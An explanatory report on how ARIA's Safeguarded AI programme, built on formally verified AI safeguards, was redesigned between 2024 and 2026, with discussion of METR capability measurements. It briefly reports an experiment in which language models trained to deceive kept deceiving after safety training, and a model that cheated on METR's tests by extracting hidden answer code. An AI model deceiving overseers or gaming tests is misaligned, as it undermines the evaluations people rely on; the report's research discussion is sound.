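# How and why ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme, 2024–2026

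## What did the Safeguarded AI programme set out to do?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with a plan for letting powerful AI systems run things like electricity grids, but only after a mathematical proof of safety. By May 2026 its leaders had cancelled one of its three parts, redirected another to different problems and rewritten the goal. The main reason they gave was that AI had improved faster than they expected. This seems puzzling, because the programme existed to prepare for very capable AI.

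The UK government set up ARIA in 2022 to fund ambitious "moonshot" research. The agency was modelled on DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (Amin and Wichers, *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*). ARIA gives its programme directors considerable freedom. In a 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, the director of Safeguarded AI said that the agency backs directors "to steer into new directions before the picture is complete".

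That director was David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. According to the programme's original web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he had spent five years working on how mathematics could guarantee reliable AI; the programme grew out of his 2022 Open Agency Architecture. Nora Ammann joined him as technical specialist. She explained in *New executive team and board PIBBSS* that to take the job she was stepping down as director of PIBBSS, an AI safety research initiative she had co-founded and led since 2021.

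The Next Web (2024) reported the programme's launch on 11 April 2024. In its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA committed the £59 million over four years and opened a first funding call worth £3.5 million. Dalrymple compared the assurance he wanted for AI with what people already expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

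ARIA publishes the plan for each programme as a "thesis". Dalrymple published v1.0 in February 2024 and a revision, v1.1, later that year. The revision, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), is the fullest statement of the original plan. Dalrymple wrote that the UK's AI Safety Institute did technical work that fed directly into policy, while ARIA would look for methods that might open new options in 3 to 10 years.

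### Why testing was not enough

Dalrymple begins his case with the two usual ways of checking an AI model before release. In an evaluation, or "eval", the developer puts a finite set of questions to the model, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the rate is below some threshold, the developer releases the model to the public. Dalrymple objects that unsafe answers prove there is a problem, but a clean result doesn't show how the model will respond to requests worded differently from those in the set. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly (AI developers call this "scaffolding"), and there are even more ways of doing that than there are possible prompts.

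In red-teaming, skilled users replace the fixed list of questions and try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. If they find nothing, the developer releases the model. These users can think of tests that a fixed list leaves out, but they are slow and expensive, and they still can't try everything.

Dalrymple went further and argued that techniques of this kind, which try to make an existing model safer, cannot be relied on even in combination. He cited an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, published in January 2024, in which language models trained to deceive kept doing so after safety training. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but because the researchers planted the deception themselves, it doesn't show how often such behaviour arises on its own. The case for a new approach rests more on the argument about coverage than on this result.

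What he wanted instead was a statement of this form, where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions for the system once it is in use:

*For every starting condition C in I, the probability that events take an unsafe course is at most p per cent.*

An eval estimates a rate over the cases its designers thought to include, whereas the statement above must hold for every member of I, tested or not. It still allows some risk, because p can be above zero. Dalrymple asked for a number that engineers could defend, as they do for other critical infrastructure.

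### The gatekeeper workflow

He proposed to reach such a number with a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets another AI system act only if that system's actions are shown to meet an agreed safety specification. Developers would make the gatekeeper's several components by adapting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. For example, a grid operator might want an AI controller to decide from moment to moment how much power each station and battery supplies.

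The operator first needs a *world model*, which here means an explicit mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI will act, written so that people can audit it. In machine learning, the phrase often refers instead to a neural network's internal picture of its surroundings, which nobody can read. The description has a state space (every condition the grid could be in) and dynamics (the rules by which one condition leads to the next). Frontier models would help engineers write it by taking physical parameters from spreadsheets and design drawings, extracting equations from scientific papers and proposing corrections where the data conflict. The engineers would then check the result, because every later guarantee depends on it.

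Such a model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may be able to assign good probabilities to some unknowns, such as tomorrow's wind. For others, the engineer may be able to list the possibilities but have no sensible way to assign probabilities to them, and a careful guarantee must then hold under the worst possibility on the list.

The *specification* is a formal statement of what counts as safe or correct. It is often an upper bound on the probability of harm. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Such a rule is about people and equipment, so writing it requires a world model in which injuries can occur. Rules that mention only the AI's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as that a small change in a measurement does not flip the decision,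 but they can't express physical safety.

The operator then trains the controller (a "policy" in machine learning), a neural network that takes in measurements and outputs actions. Developers would start with a frontier model, then train it further and shrink it into a network that performs the task well and is easy to verify. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the model covers, whereas testing checks only some of those cases. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation can become a new training example.

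Finding the proof is the hard part, and Dalrymple meant AI to do that as well. A frontier model adapted for the purpose would search for a proof that the controller keeps within the bound, and would deliver it as a *proof certificate*, which may be hard to find but which a small trusted program can check. This addresses the worry about using AI to vouch for AI, because a faulty proof fails the check however persuasive it looks, so nobody has to trust the model that found it. The checking program is short enough for people to verify. Apart from the checker, people still have to trust that the world model is accurate and that the specification states the right requirements.

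The controller starts operating only then, with a *backup policy* in reserve. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations, and the system switches to it whenever verification of the main policy fails. Separate software checks whether incoming measurements still fit the world model, because a proof based on that model is of little use if the model no longer resembles the real grid.

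Dalrymple wanted to use general-purpose AI to build controllers for specific jobs that someone could prove things about, rather than to prove a chatbot safe. He was not sure that AI could find the proofs, so Version 1.1 also accepted a weaker kind of certificate, the recorded trace of a randomised calculation whose method is provably right in the long run or probably right to within a small error. A checker can confirm that the calculation followed the method and used properly generated random numbers, but this establishes much less than checking a proof would.

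### A certificate in one line

A small case makes the difference between testing and proving concrete. Let x be the drift of the grid's frequency from its target, in units where 1 is the most that the equipment tolerates. Suppose that the controller halves the drift at every step, so that the world model, with the controller included, is

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t).

The specification is that a grid which starts within |x| ≤ 1 stays within |x| ≤ 1 for ever.

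A tester would pick some starting points and run them. From 0.9, the drift falls to 0.45 and then 0.225, so the run passes. A thousand such runs would also pass, but there would still be infinitely many untested starting points between any two of them. Nobody would worry about those gaps in this example. But if a large neural network replaced the halving rule, a tester would have no grounds for ruling out a narrow band of inputs on which it does something strange.

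The certificate is the function V(x) = x². One line of algebra gives its value after a step:

V(x(t+1)) = (0.5·x(t))² = 0.25·x(t)² = 0.25·V(x(t)).

V shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step, and |x| ≤ 1 holds exactly when V ≤ 1. A grid that starts anywhere in the permitted range therefore stays there at every later step, including from starting points that no tester would have tried.

Mathematicians call a function of this kind a Lyapunov function. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis, gives it as the standard example of an object that is much easier to check than to find. In this case it was also easy to find, because x² is the obvious first guess. Writing such a function by hand is impractical for a system with many interacting variables and a neural network in the loop, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as V. The checker still has to confirm that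 V falls.

A similar method gives the probabilities that the programme needed. Suppose the dynamics are partly random, V is never negative, V is at least 1 in every unsafe condition, and V does not rise *on average* from one step to the next. Then, if the system starts where V is 0.01, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 1 in 100. Certificates based on this idea are called supermartingales, and Dalrymple listed a version of them among the kinds he hoped to bring into a single proof language.

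The example also shows that a certificate cannot guarantee safety if the world model is wrong. If the real grid followed x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t), a drift of 0.95 would grow past the limit at the next step, even though the algebra above would still be correct. Proof replaces the need to trust the controller with a need to trust the world model, which is why Dalrymple put so much weight on models that people can read.

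### Three areas, each with a sceptic to answer

Dalrymple said that guarantees of this sort received very little research funding because most people thought they were impossible or impractical. He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a different sceptical claim.

The tooling area, which Dalrymple called Scaffolding, was meant to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. It would provide software that let experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems, along with a language for proofs and a program to check the proofs. Models from different fields had to fit together, so that a lockdown in a model of an epidemic would change the demand for electricity in a model of the grid. This required an unusual amount of pure mathematics, because engineers already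 use differential equations, Markov chains (models that move at random from state to state) and dozens of other formalisms, and Dalrymple wanted one framework general enough to contain them all. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 funded projects on the theory alone. Other teams were to build the software and the interfaces, and social scientists were to work out how the people affected by a system could decide what level of risk is acceptable.

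The machine-learning area was meant to address a second objection, that training an AI system to satisfy such a specification would never be economically competitive. It was to produce, in simulation, a controller for a complex and important system, with verified bounds on its risk and better performance and resilience than uncertified rivals. ARIA set aside £18 million for this work as a single award to one organisation, with four technical objectives ranging from writing world models to training policies.

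The applications area had to answer the commercial objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if provably safe systems existed. Its goal was an organisation that kept such a system in real production use. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understood in principle and that were hard mainly because they had so many parts. They should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, have an existing method to beat, and belong to a field where doubts about reliability were holding automation back. Balancing the electricity grid fitted well. ARIA put the cost in Britain at £7 billion for 2022/3, so even small improvements would save a lot. Supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks were also on the list. An early phase would fund a wide group to gather requirements and draft models by hand, and two to four full teams would follow. In April 2025 the University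 of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that the university would lead two projects in a first group of nine teams.

v1.1 promised that the programme would end with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. An AI system would improve the performance and robustness of existing operations, either by controlling them directly or by advising the people who do, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. This goal was less ambitious than the applications area's own target of a system in production, but more ambitious than the simulated controller expected from the machine-learning area. Dalrymple wrote that any one of the three areas' demonstrations would make the programme valuable, and that all three together would mark out "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

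He insisted on economic value because the demonstration was also meant to persuade scientists that AI with guarantees could be both useful and ready in time. If it did, rival developers could rationally agree to use their most powerful systems only with such guarantees, according to a game-theoretic argument in the thesis.

### The order of events

The main parts of the original plan lasted until late 2025. The following sequence is based on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page as it stood in 2026, and on the successive versions of the thesis. ARIA's notices of the two changes in early 2026 are undated.

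- **February 2024:** Dalrymple publishes v1.0 of the thesis.
- **April 2024:** ARIA launches the programme and opens the first call, for theory.
- **August 2024:** Dalrymple issues v1.1, which brings the applications call forward and reorganises the machine-learning area.
- **April 2025:** Nine teams receive funding for the first phase of applications.
- **28 November 2025:** ARIA explains that it has stopped the selection for the machine-learning award and will enlarge the toolkit.
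- **Early 2026:** ARIA drops the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications (software that senses or controls physical processes) and makes cybersecurity the main focus. The teams already at work carry on to their scheduled end.
- **Early 2026:** Dalrymple becomes technical adviser, and Ammann succeeds him as director.
- **May 2026:** Ammann publishes v2.0. Scaffolding becomes Tooling, applications become Technical Area 2, and the stated goal is now societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm that AI makes possible.
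- **By autumn 2026:** ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.
- **End of 2027:** The programme is due to finish.

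## Why did ARIA redesign and then cancel the £18 million machine-learning award?

Dalrymple began revising the programme within months of its launch. His 2024 changes shaped the machine-learning award that ARIA cancelled a year later, and he gave a practical reason for each one. In November 2025, ARIA explained the cancellation by saying that AI was improving faster than expected. Dalrymple had not given that reason for any of the 2024 changes.

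### From v1.0 to v1.1

Dalrymple made the changes in two rounds, and both resulting texts are labelled v1.1. In the first round, he changed only the order of the funding calls. v1.0 had put the applications call last, and feedback pointed to a risk that the tools would not suit the fields they were meant for. He therefore moved the applications call to second, straight after the theory call, so that specialists in fields such as energy could tell the other teams early what they needed. The machine-learning area stayed as it was, with a warning that its structure might change.

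The area's structure changed in the second round, which was complete by August 2024. v1.0 had split the area into formal subareas. Dalrymple now expected to give all the work to a single organisation, so he replaced the subareas with four objectives for that organisation.

*World modelling* meant training AI assistants to translate between ordinary language and a formal language that a computer can reason over. The assistants would extract data and equations from documents, update a model as measurements arrived from a running system, and discuss the model's components with engineers or one another, much as programmers review each other's code.

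*Coherent reasoning* was the objective missing from v1.0. A world model of a national grid contains so many interacting unknowns that calculating the exact probability of a blackout may be impossible in practice. One remedy is amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network to answer such questions quickly, so that most of the computation happens during training rather than each time someone asks. Another is to use a neural network to choose where a conventional search algorithm looks first. Dalrymple contrasted both with asking a language model, whose answers to separate questions may be inconsistent. It might put the probability of a blackout tomorrow at 2 per cent and the probability of both a storm and a blackout tomorrow at 3 per cent, although the second cannot exceed the first.

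*Safety guarantees* meant using the world model and the reasoning methods to check whether an action or plan meets the specification. *Policy training* meant producing the controller and its backup. Two of the techniques on Dalrymple's list show how much these objectives depended on each other. In "probabilistic shielding", developers use the verifier during training to rule out any action it would reject, so the controller never tries it. In "runtime verification", they build a fast verifier into the finished controller to check its decisions as it makes them, which helps when checking every case beforehand would take far too long. ARIA later warned applicants not to tackle the four objectives in isolation or one after another. The need to work on them together is also the best argument for giving them all to one organisation.

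Dalrymple moved the social-science work on acceptable risk from the machine-learning area to the tooling area. He said that decisions about risk were part of the groundwork for any successful application, and that he wanted several academic groups to study them openly, whereas the machine-learning organisation would keep much of its research secret. He planned for two to four teams, but ARIA eventually funded six, with backgrounds ranging from economics and law to practical philosophy.

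### Weaker guarantees

The most important revision changed what would count as a guarantee. In v1.0, ARIA had asked the machine-learning area for *sound bounds* on risk. In v1.1, it also allowed estimates that are only *asymptotically correct*.

Suppose the world model implies that a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout within a year, but nobody has worked this out yet. A sound bound is a figure that the true probability provably does not exceed, such as 1 in 100. It may be higher than necessary, but it is never too low if the world model is right.

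An estimate is asymptotically correct if it approaches the true probability as the amount of computation grows without limit. The simplest way to get one is to simulate the year many times and count how often a blackout occurs. With a million simulations, the estimate would very probably lie between 0.0009 and 0.0011. But with 100 simulations, the probability of seeing no blackout at all is

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90,

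so nine times out of ten the estimate would be zero. The method is still asymptotically correct, because that property promises nothing about any particular amount of computation.

A middle position is to draw a conclusion from a finite number of simulations, accepting that chance could make it wrong. If an engineer runs 100 independent simulations and sees no blackout, a true blackout probability of 3 per cent or more is hard to believe, because it would produce that result less than one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

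Dalrymple now accepted all three kinds of answer. He placed them at levels V7, V8 and V9 of a published scale of verification methods, with V9 for sound bounds backed by certificates. He accepted asymptotic estimates, at V7, on the condition that for unknowns without sensible probabilities, the system searched for the worst case instead of averaging over the possibilities, although the search might still miss the worst case.

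Dalrymple's stated reason for the change was that the original list left out approaches he wanted to explore. The change was also a concession, because an organisation could now meet the award's technical objectives without proving a limit that holds for every starting condition. His case against testing had rested on such a limit, which only a sound bound provides. The concession fits his doubts about whether AI could find the proofs.

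By then the programme had a scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks. He held the post by August 2024, when ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) listed him alongside Dalrymple as a supporter of the future machine-learning organisation. The request doesn't state when he joined. Although v1.1 appeared at about the same time, neither document credits him with its wider range of guarantees. Dalrymple attributed the revisions in general to public feedback and discussions with experts, without naming anyone.

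### A new institution as well as a research project

The August request was the award's first call. ARIA was looking for a single non-profit organisation in the UK, either new or affiliated to an existing body. It wanted to hear from possible founders, AI companies and infrastructure businesses. Several teams would write full proposals in a preliminary Phase 1, and one of them would win the award in Phase 2.

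ARIA promised to open Phase 1 "later this year", meaning 2024, but missed that date. An undated revision of its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* moved Phase 1 to 2025 without explaining the delay, and set the award at £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget.

ARIA finally opened Phase 1 on 2 April 2025 and gave applicants four weeks to apply. Up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, would share £1 million and have 3.5 months to prepare their proposals. ARIA opened Phase 2 on 25 June, with a deadline of 1 October. Anyone could apply, including teams that had received nothing in Phase 1. The winner would work from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended in December 2027.

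ARIA set demanding conditions because it thought success would be dangerous. A method for making an AI system meet any specification would work just as well for a harmful one. The plan also required the organisation to keep a very capable AI, unsafe to release, in a secure environment and use it to produce narrower systems. ARIA therefore wanted an organisation that would set new standards of governance and security.

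For-profit companies could not receive the award, and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect either to meet those standards. They could set up a non-profit affiliate, but it needed its own board and legal structure. The board's sole mission had to be ensuring that decisions about releasing models, code or even ideas served humanity. Applicants had to explain how they would protect the organisation's non-profit status from later changes and stop a successor or spin-off from taking its inventions. They also had to plan security that could prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) and of concrete ideas for algorithms.

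Applicants also needed evidence of at least £3.6 million from other funders, a fifth of ARIA's contribution. These funders could make their money conditional on ARIA's decision, but an organisation that might not yet exist still had to persuade them within a few months. In the earlier requests, ARIA had suggested that the organisation keep most of its inventions as trade secrets, but by 2025 it had dropped that preference and asked applicants to propose their own approach.

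The winner had to do difficult research and create a new institution at the same time. In the Phase 2 application, ARIA allowed up to 40 pages for nine organisational questions and up to 10 pages for five technical ones.

Little is known about the Phase 1 teams. When ARIA opened Phase 2, it said it had funded "a handful of teams". In its later summary of the closed call, it repeated the maximum of five but did not say how many it had funded. ARIA's list of funded projects in August 2026 included the theory teams but none from Phase 1 of the machine-learning award. Five teams sharing the £1 million equally would have received £200,000 each, but ARIA has not confirmed the number of teams or the equal split on these pages.

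It is equally hard to find out what the teams have published since. The grants paid only for proposals, so a team could meet its obligations without producing a paper. ARIA allowed applicants to publish their answers to the governance questions, which might have helped others who were trying to found a safety organisation. But ARIA's pages don't name the teams, so readers cannot tell from them whether any later paper or organisation came out of Phase 1.

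### How ARIA stopped the selection

The only detailed account of the cancellation is the interview with Dalrymple that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He recalled mentioning to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not select no team for Phase 2. He said a dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default".

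The technology chief replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could, and that he quickly agreed once he saw that they could. They then called the chief executive, who told them to go ahead. Dalrymple presented the speed of the decision as a benefit of the freedom ARIA gives its directors. He mentioned no outside reviewer or committee.

Dalrymple gave no date for the decision to cancel, but it must fall between the opening of Phase 2 on 25 June and the interview's publication. He said he had not thought of abandoning the process "so close to applications closing", which suggests the weeks around the 1 October deadline, probably late September or October. ARIA also seems likely to have acted before it would have chosen a winner, since Dalrymple was still predicting the outcome. In the call, ARIA had scheduled its review of the proposals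 for 27 October and its decision on them for 17 November, although elsewhere in the call it told applicants to expect that decision in December.

How much weight Dalrymple's prediction deserves depends partly on whether ARIA stopped before or after the 1 October deadline. Before the deadline, he could not have read all the final proposals. He may have known the Phase 1 teams fairly well, since ARIA had offered each at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with him and Bengio, but the competition was also open to others. If the conversation took place after the deadline, he could have based his prediction on the applications themselves, but his wording fits either date.

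### A shortage of good applicants, or less need for the work?

ARIA may have cancelled the award because it could not find an organisation able to do the work, or because the work had lost so much value that it was no longer worth £18 million, even if done well. The first reason would be a practical setback, whereas the second would support ARIA's explanation that AI progress had overtaken the plan.

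A prediction that nobody will win doesn't by itself favour either reading. Let q be the probability that a team succeeds, B the benefit of its success beyond what ordinary frontier models would provide anyway, and C the cost of the award. Funding the team makes sense only if

q × B > C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that C is £18 million and B is £60 million. A team with a 40 per cent chance of success has an expected benefit of £24 million, which is more than C, so it should get the award. If frontier models will soon do half of the work for free, B drops to £30 million and the same team's expected benefit drops to £12 million. The team should then not get the award, even though it is as capable as before. A team would need a better than 60 per cent chance of success to justify the award. Dalrymple would therefore have expected no winner if the applicants were weak, if the work had lost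 value, or both.

Decent circumstantial evidence suggests a shortage of suitable applicants. The conditions excluded the organisations with the most experience of frontier models unless they set up an independent non-profit. New founders also had to raise outside money and recruit leading researchers within months. ARIA had foreseen the problem in April 2025, when it warned that "we may choose to fund zero teams" if none inspired enough confidence. That warning concerned the quality of the teams, not the value of the work.

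ARIA also accepted late, shorter Phase 1 proposals until 17 August, which could earn applicants a meeting with the programme's leaders but no money. The day after Phase 2 opened, ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025), a notice on the Global Talent Jobs board, advertised the £18 million grant to "a single founding team or entity". These steps are weak evidence that ARIA had too few good candidates, because any funder that wanted a wide choice would also take them.

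The evidence for a fall in value is more direct. Dalrymple gave it as his reason in the same sentence as the prediction, and he did not complain about the applicants. ARIA's next steps also fit his account. If ARIA had still wanted the research and only lacked a good candidate, it could have extended the deadline, relaxed its eligibility rules or divided the money among several groups. Instead it gave up the whole area. Neither of the two main technical areas in v2.0, published in May 2026, was a successor to the cancelled one.

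Dei Vilkinsons, chief executive of HASH, a start-up that ARIA funds, described the change in similar terms. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), he wrote that ARIA had reallocated the money intended for fine-tuning frontier models because it no longer considered such fine-tuning a precondition for using the programme's mathematical tools. This helps to explain what "lower value" meant in practice, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Vilkinsons was summarising ARIA's new thesis and his company works on the part of the programme that ARIA enlarged.

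Dalrymple's own account also calls for caution, because he was explaining a decision he had helped make, in an interview on his employer's website. If ARIA had failed to attract a credible applicant, it would have had good reason to talk about the progress of AI instead, both to protect itself and out of courtesy to the applicants. He did not say in the interview how many teams applied, how reviewers rated them or whether any of them had found the £3.6 million. Without this information, a shortage of good applicants remains possible.

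The application form partly resolves this difficulty, because it made the value of the work part of the test for each team. In April 2025, ARIA asked applicants to choose a measure of progress for each of the four objectives and measure how well off-the-shelf tools scored on it. They then had to predict how much their own work would change the scores over two years, taking into account general improvements in AI and "assuming no slowdown". So ARIA was already considering whether ordinary AI progress could make the project it was about to fund unnecessary. A strong team could fail this test if frontier models would soon produce the same results anyway.

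This also helps explain why ARIA advertised an award whose value was already falling. Dalrymple said in November that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. If so, some of the surprises came before ARIA opened Phase 2 in June and invited proposals of up to 50 pages. His own answer seems to be that nobody had thought of stopping. ARIA kept to the timetable for its calls until someone from outside the programme team asked whether it had to. On this view, doubts had built up gradually before ARIA made a sudden decision.

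On balance, the fall in value better explains why ARIA abandoned the area for good. A disappointing field may have made Dalrymple more confident that nobody would win and made the decision easier, but it would not explain why ARIA never tried again.

### Too little time

The timetable was a problem in its own right. The winner would have begun about 21 months after the programme's launch and would have had at most two years, including the time it took to hire staff and set up secure computing. The plan that ARIA gave to applicants also tied the new organisation closely to the work of other teams:

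| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The machine-learning organisation starts work |
| May 2026 | It approves the requirements for the toolkit's software and interfaces |
| July 2026 | ARIA reduces the applications to between two and four |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over a full description of the modelling and proof language |
| August–September 2027 | The software teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance of their code |
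| End of 2027 | The application teams deliver working products or real pilots, and the programme ends |

A newly founded organisation would have had to approve the requirements for other people's software within about five months. It would then have waited until September 2026 for a complete description of the language its AI systems were supposed to write models and proofs in. The finished software would have arrived three or four months before the programme ended. Early prototypes would have helped, but the application teams needed time to build the machine-learning results into products due by the same final deadline. Any serious delay in one part of the work would have held up the others.

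ARIA caused part of this time shortage. It opened Phase 1 at least three months later than it had promised in August 2024, and the two-phase competition took up most of 2025. ARIA had a good reason for using two phases, which gave new teams time to think through a difficult proposal and lowered the risk of giving £18 million to the wrong team. But they also left the chosen organisation less time for research.

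The late start cannot explain the cancellation on its own, however, because ARIA already knew the end date when it opened the calls in April and June 2025. By the autumn, ARIA may have changed its view of the applicants or its expectations of frontier models, or become more aware that it was free to stop.

A late start does more harm when the competition is moving quickly. Suppose the organisation would have needed 12 months to produce something useful, and frontier models would have caught up with it 18 months after the planned start. Starting on time would have given it a six-month lead. Starting three months late would have halved that lead, even with an excellent team.

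## Had frontier models outrun the plan, and can they do the cancelled team's work?

Dalrymple's case for cancelling the award depended on two claims, that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that they would soon acquire the skills he had planned to pay for. Public measurements support the claim about speed, although nobody can compare them with what he expected. His prediction about skills has largely come true for finding proofs, but much less so for writing specifications, and models show little sign yet of being able to train certified controllers.

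### How METR measures progress

In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple said he was responding to "a trend of the last four or five frontier models" rather than to a single release. His evidence was a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit.

METR describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. It introduced this measure, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

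p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the probability that the model succeeds, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. For a 30-minute task, t/h is 0.25 and the probability is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, so the model's 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes.

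On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

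### The models known in autumn 2025

The table shows the main results METR had published by the time of Dalrymple's interview. The values come from METR's original set of 170 tasks, as METR (2026) later listed them.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 minutes | 28–94 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 48–165 minutes |
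| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 68–281 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 minutes | 59–252 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | 81–411 minutes |

METR published the last of these nine days before the interview, so ARIA had probably cancelled the award by then.

METR's 2025 paper had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that pace, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, GPT-5 would have reached about 97 minutes five and a half months later, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about 137 minutes after nine months. METR measured 138 and 173 minutes. Doubling every four months would have given about 145 and 266. Both models were therefore ahead of the old trend, though GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well short of the faster one.

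No single result is strong evidence, because each model's confidence interval includes both predictions. Several models in a row scoring above the old trend is better evidence, and that was Dalrymple's argument. But METR tested them all on the same tasks, so a peculiarity of those tasks could have raised several scores at once.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used much the same data but found the progress less impressive. It put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024, and concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Very fast progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then.

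Whether 2025 was surprising thus depends on what a person expected beforehand. Dalrymple didn't give his earlier figures in the interview, and neither he nor ARIA seems to have published a forecast of how capable models would be in 2025. "Faster than expected" may accurately describe his surprise, but outsiders can only check that progress was faster than METR's long-run trend. The predictions that ARIA required from applicants in April 2025 might provide a baseline, but ARIA hasn't published them.

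In February 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* judged the software engineering predictions its author had recorded for 2026 on 14 January "much too conservative". This is good evidence that an informed forecaster underestimated progress, though it concerns the months after ARIA's decision.

METR had publicly raised the possibility of faster growth before ARIA made its decision. The abstract of METR's 2025 paper says the trend may have accelerated since 2024. In July 2025, a few weeks after ARIA opened the award's second phase, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gave four months as the possible new doubling time.

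### The measurements after the cancellation

The most striking results came too late to influence ARIA. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, and the same model's estimate rose to 320 minutes. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. As a result, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, so these differences show how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks.

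Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with an estimate of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

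In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of them reliable.

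In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results second-hand, from a report in *The Information*. According to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

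*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

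*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, but outside this range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early gains less impressive, but not the climb from one hour to many hours that began in 2025.

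Ammann also cited the Epoch Capabilities Index in v2.0 as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

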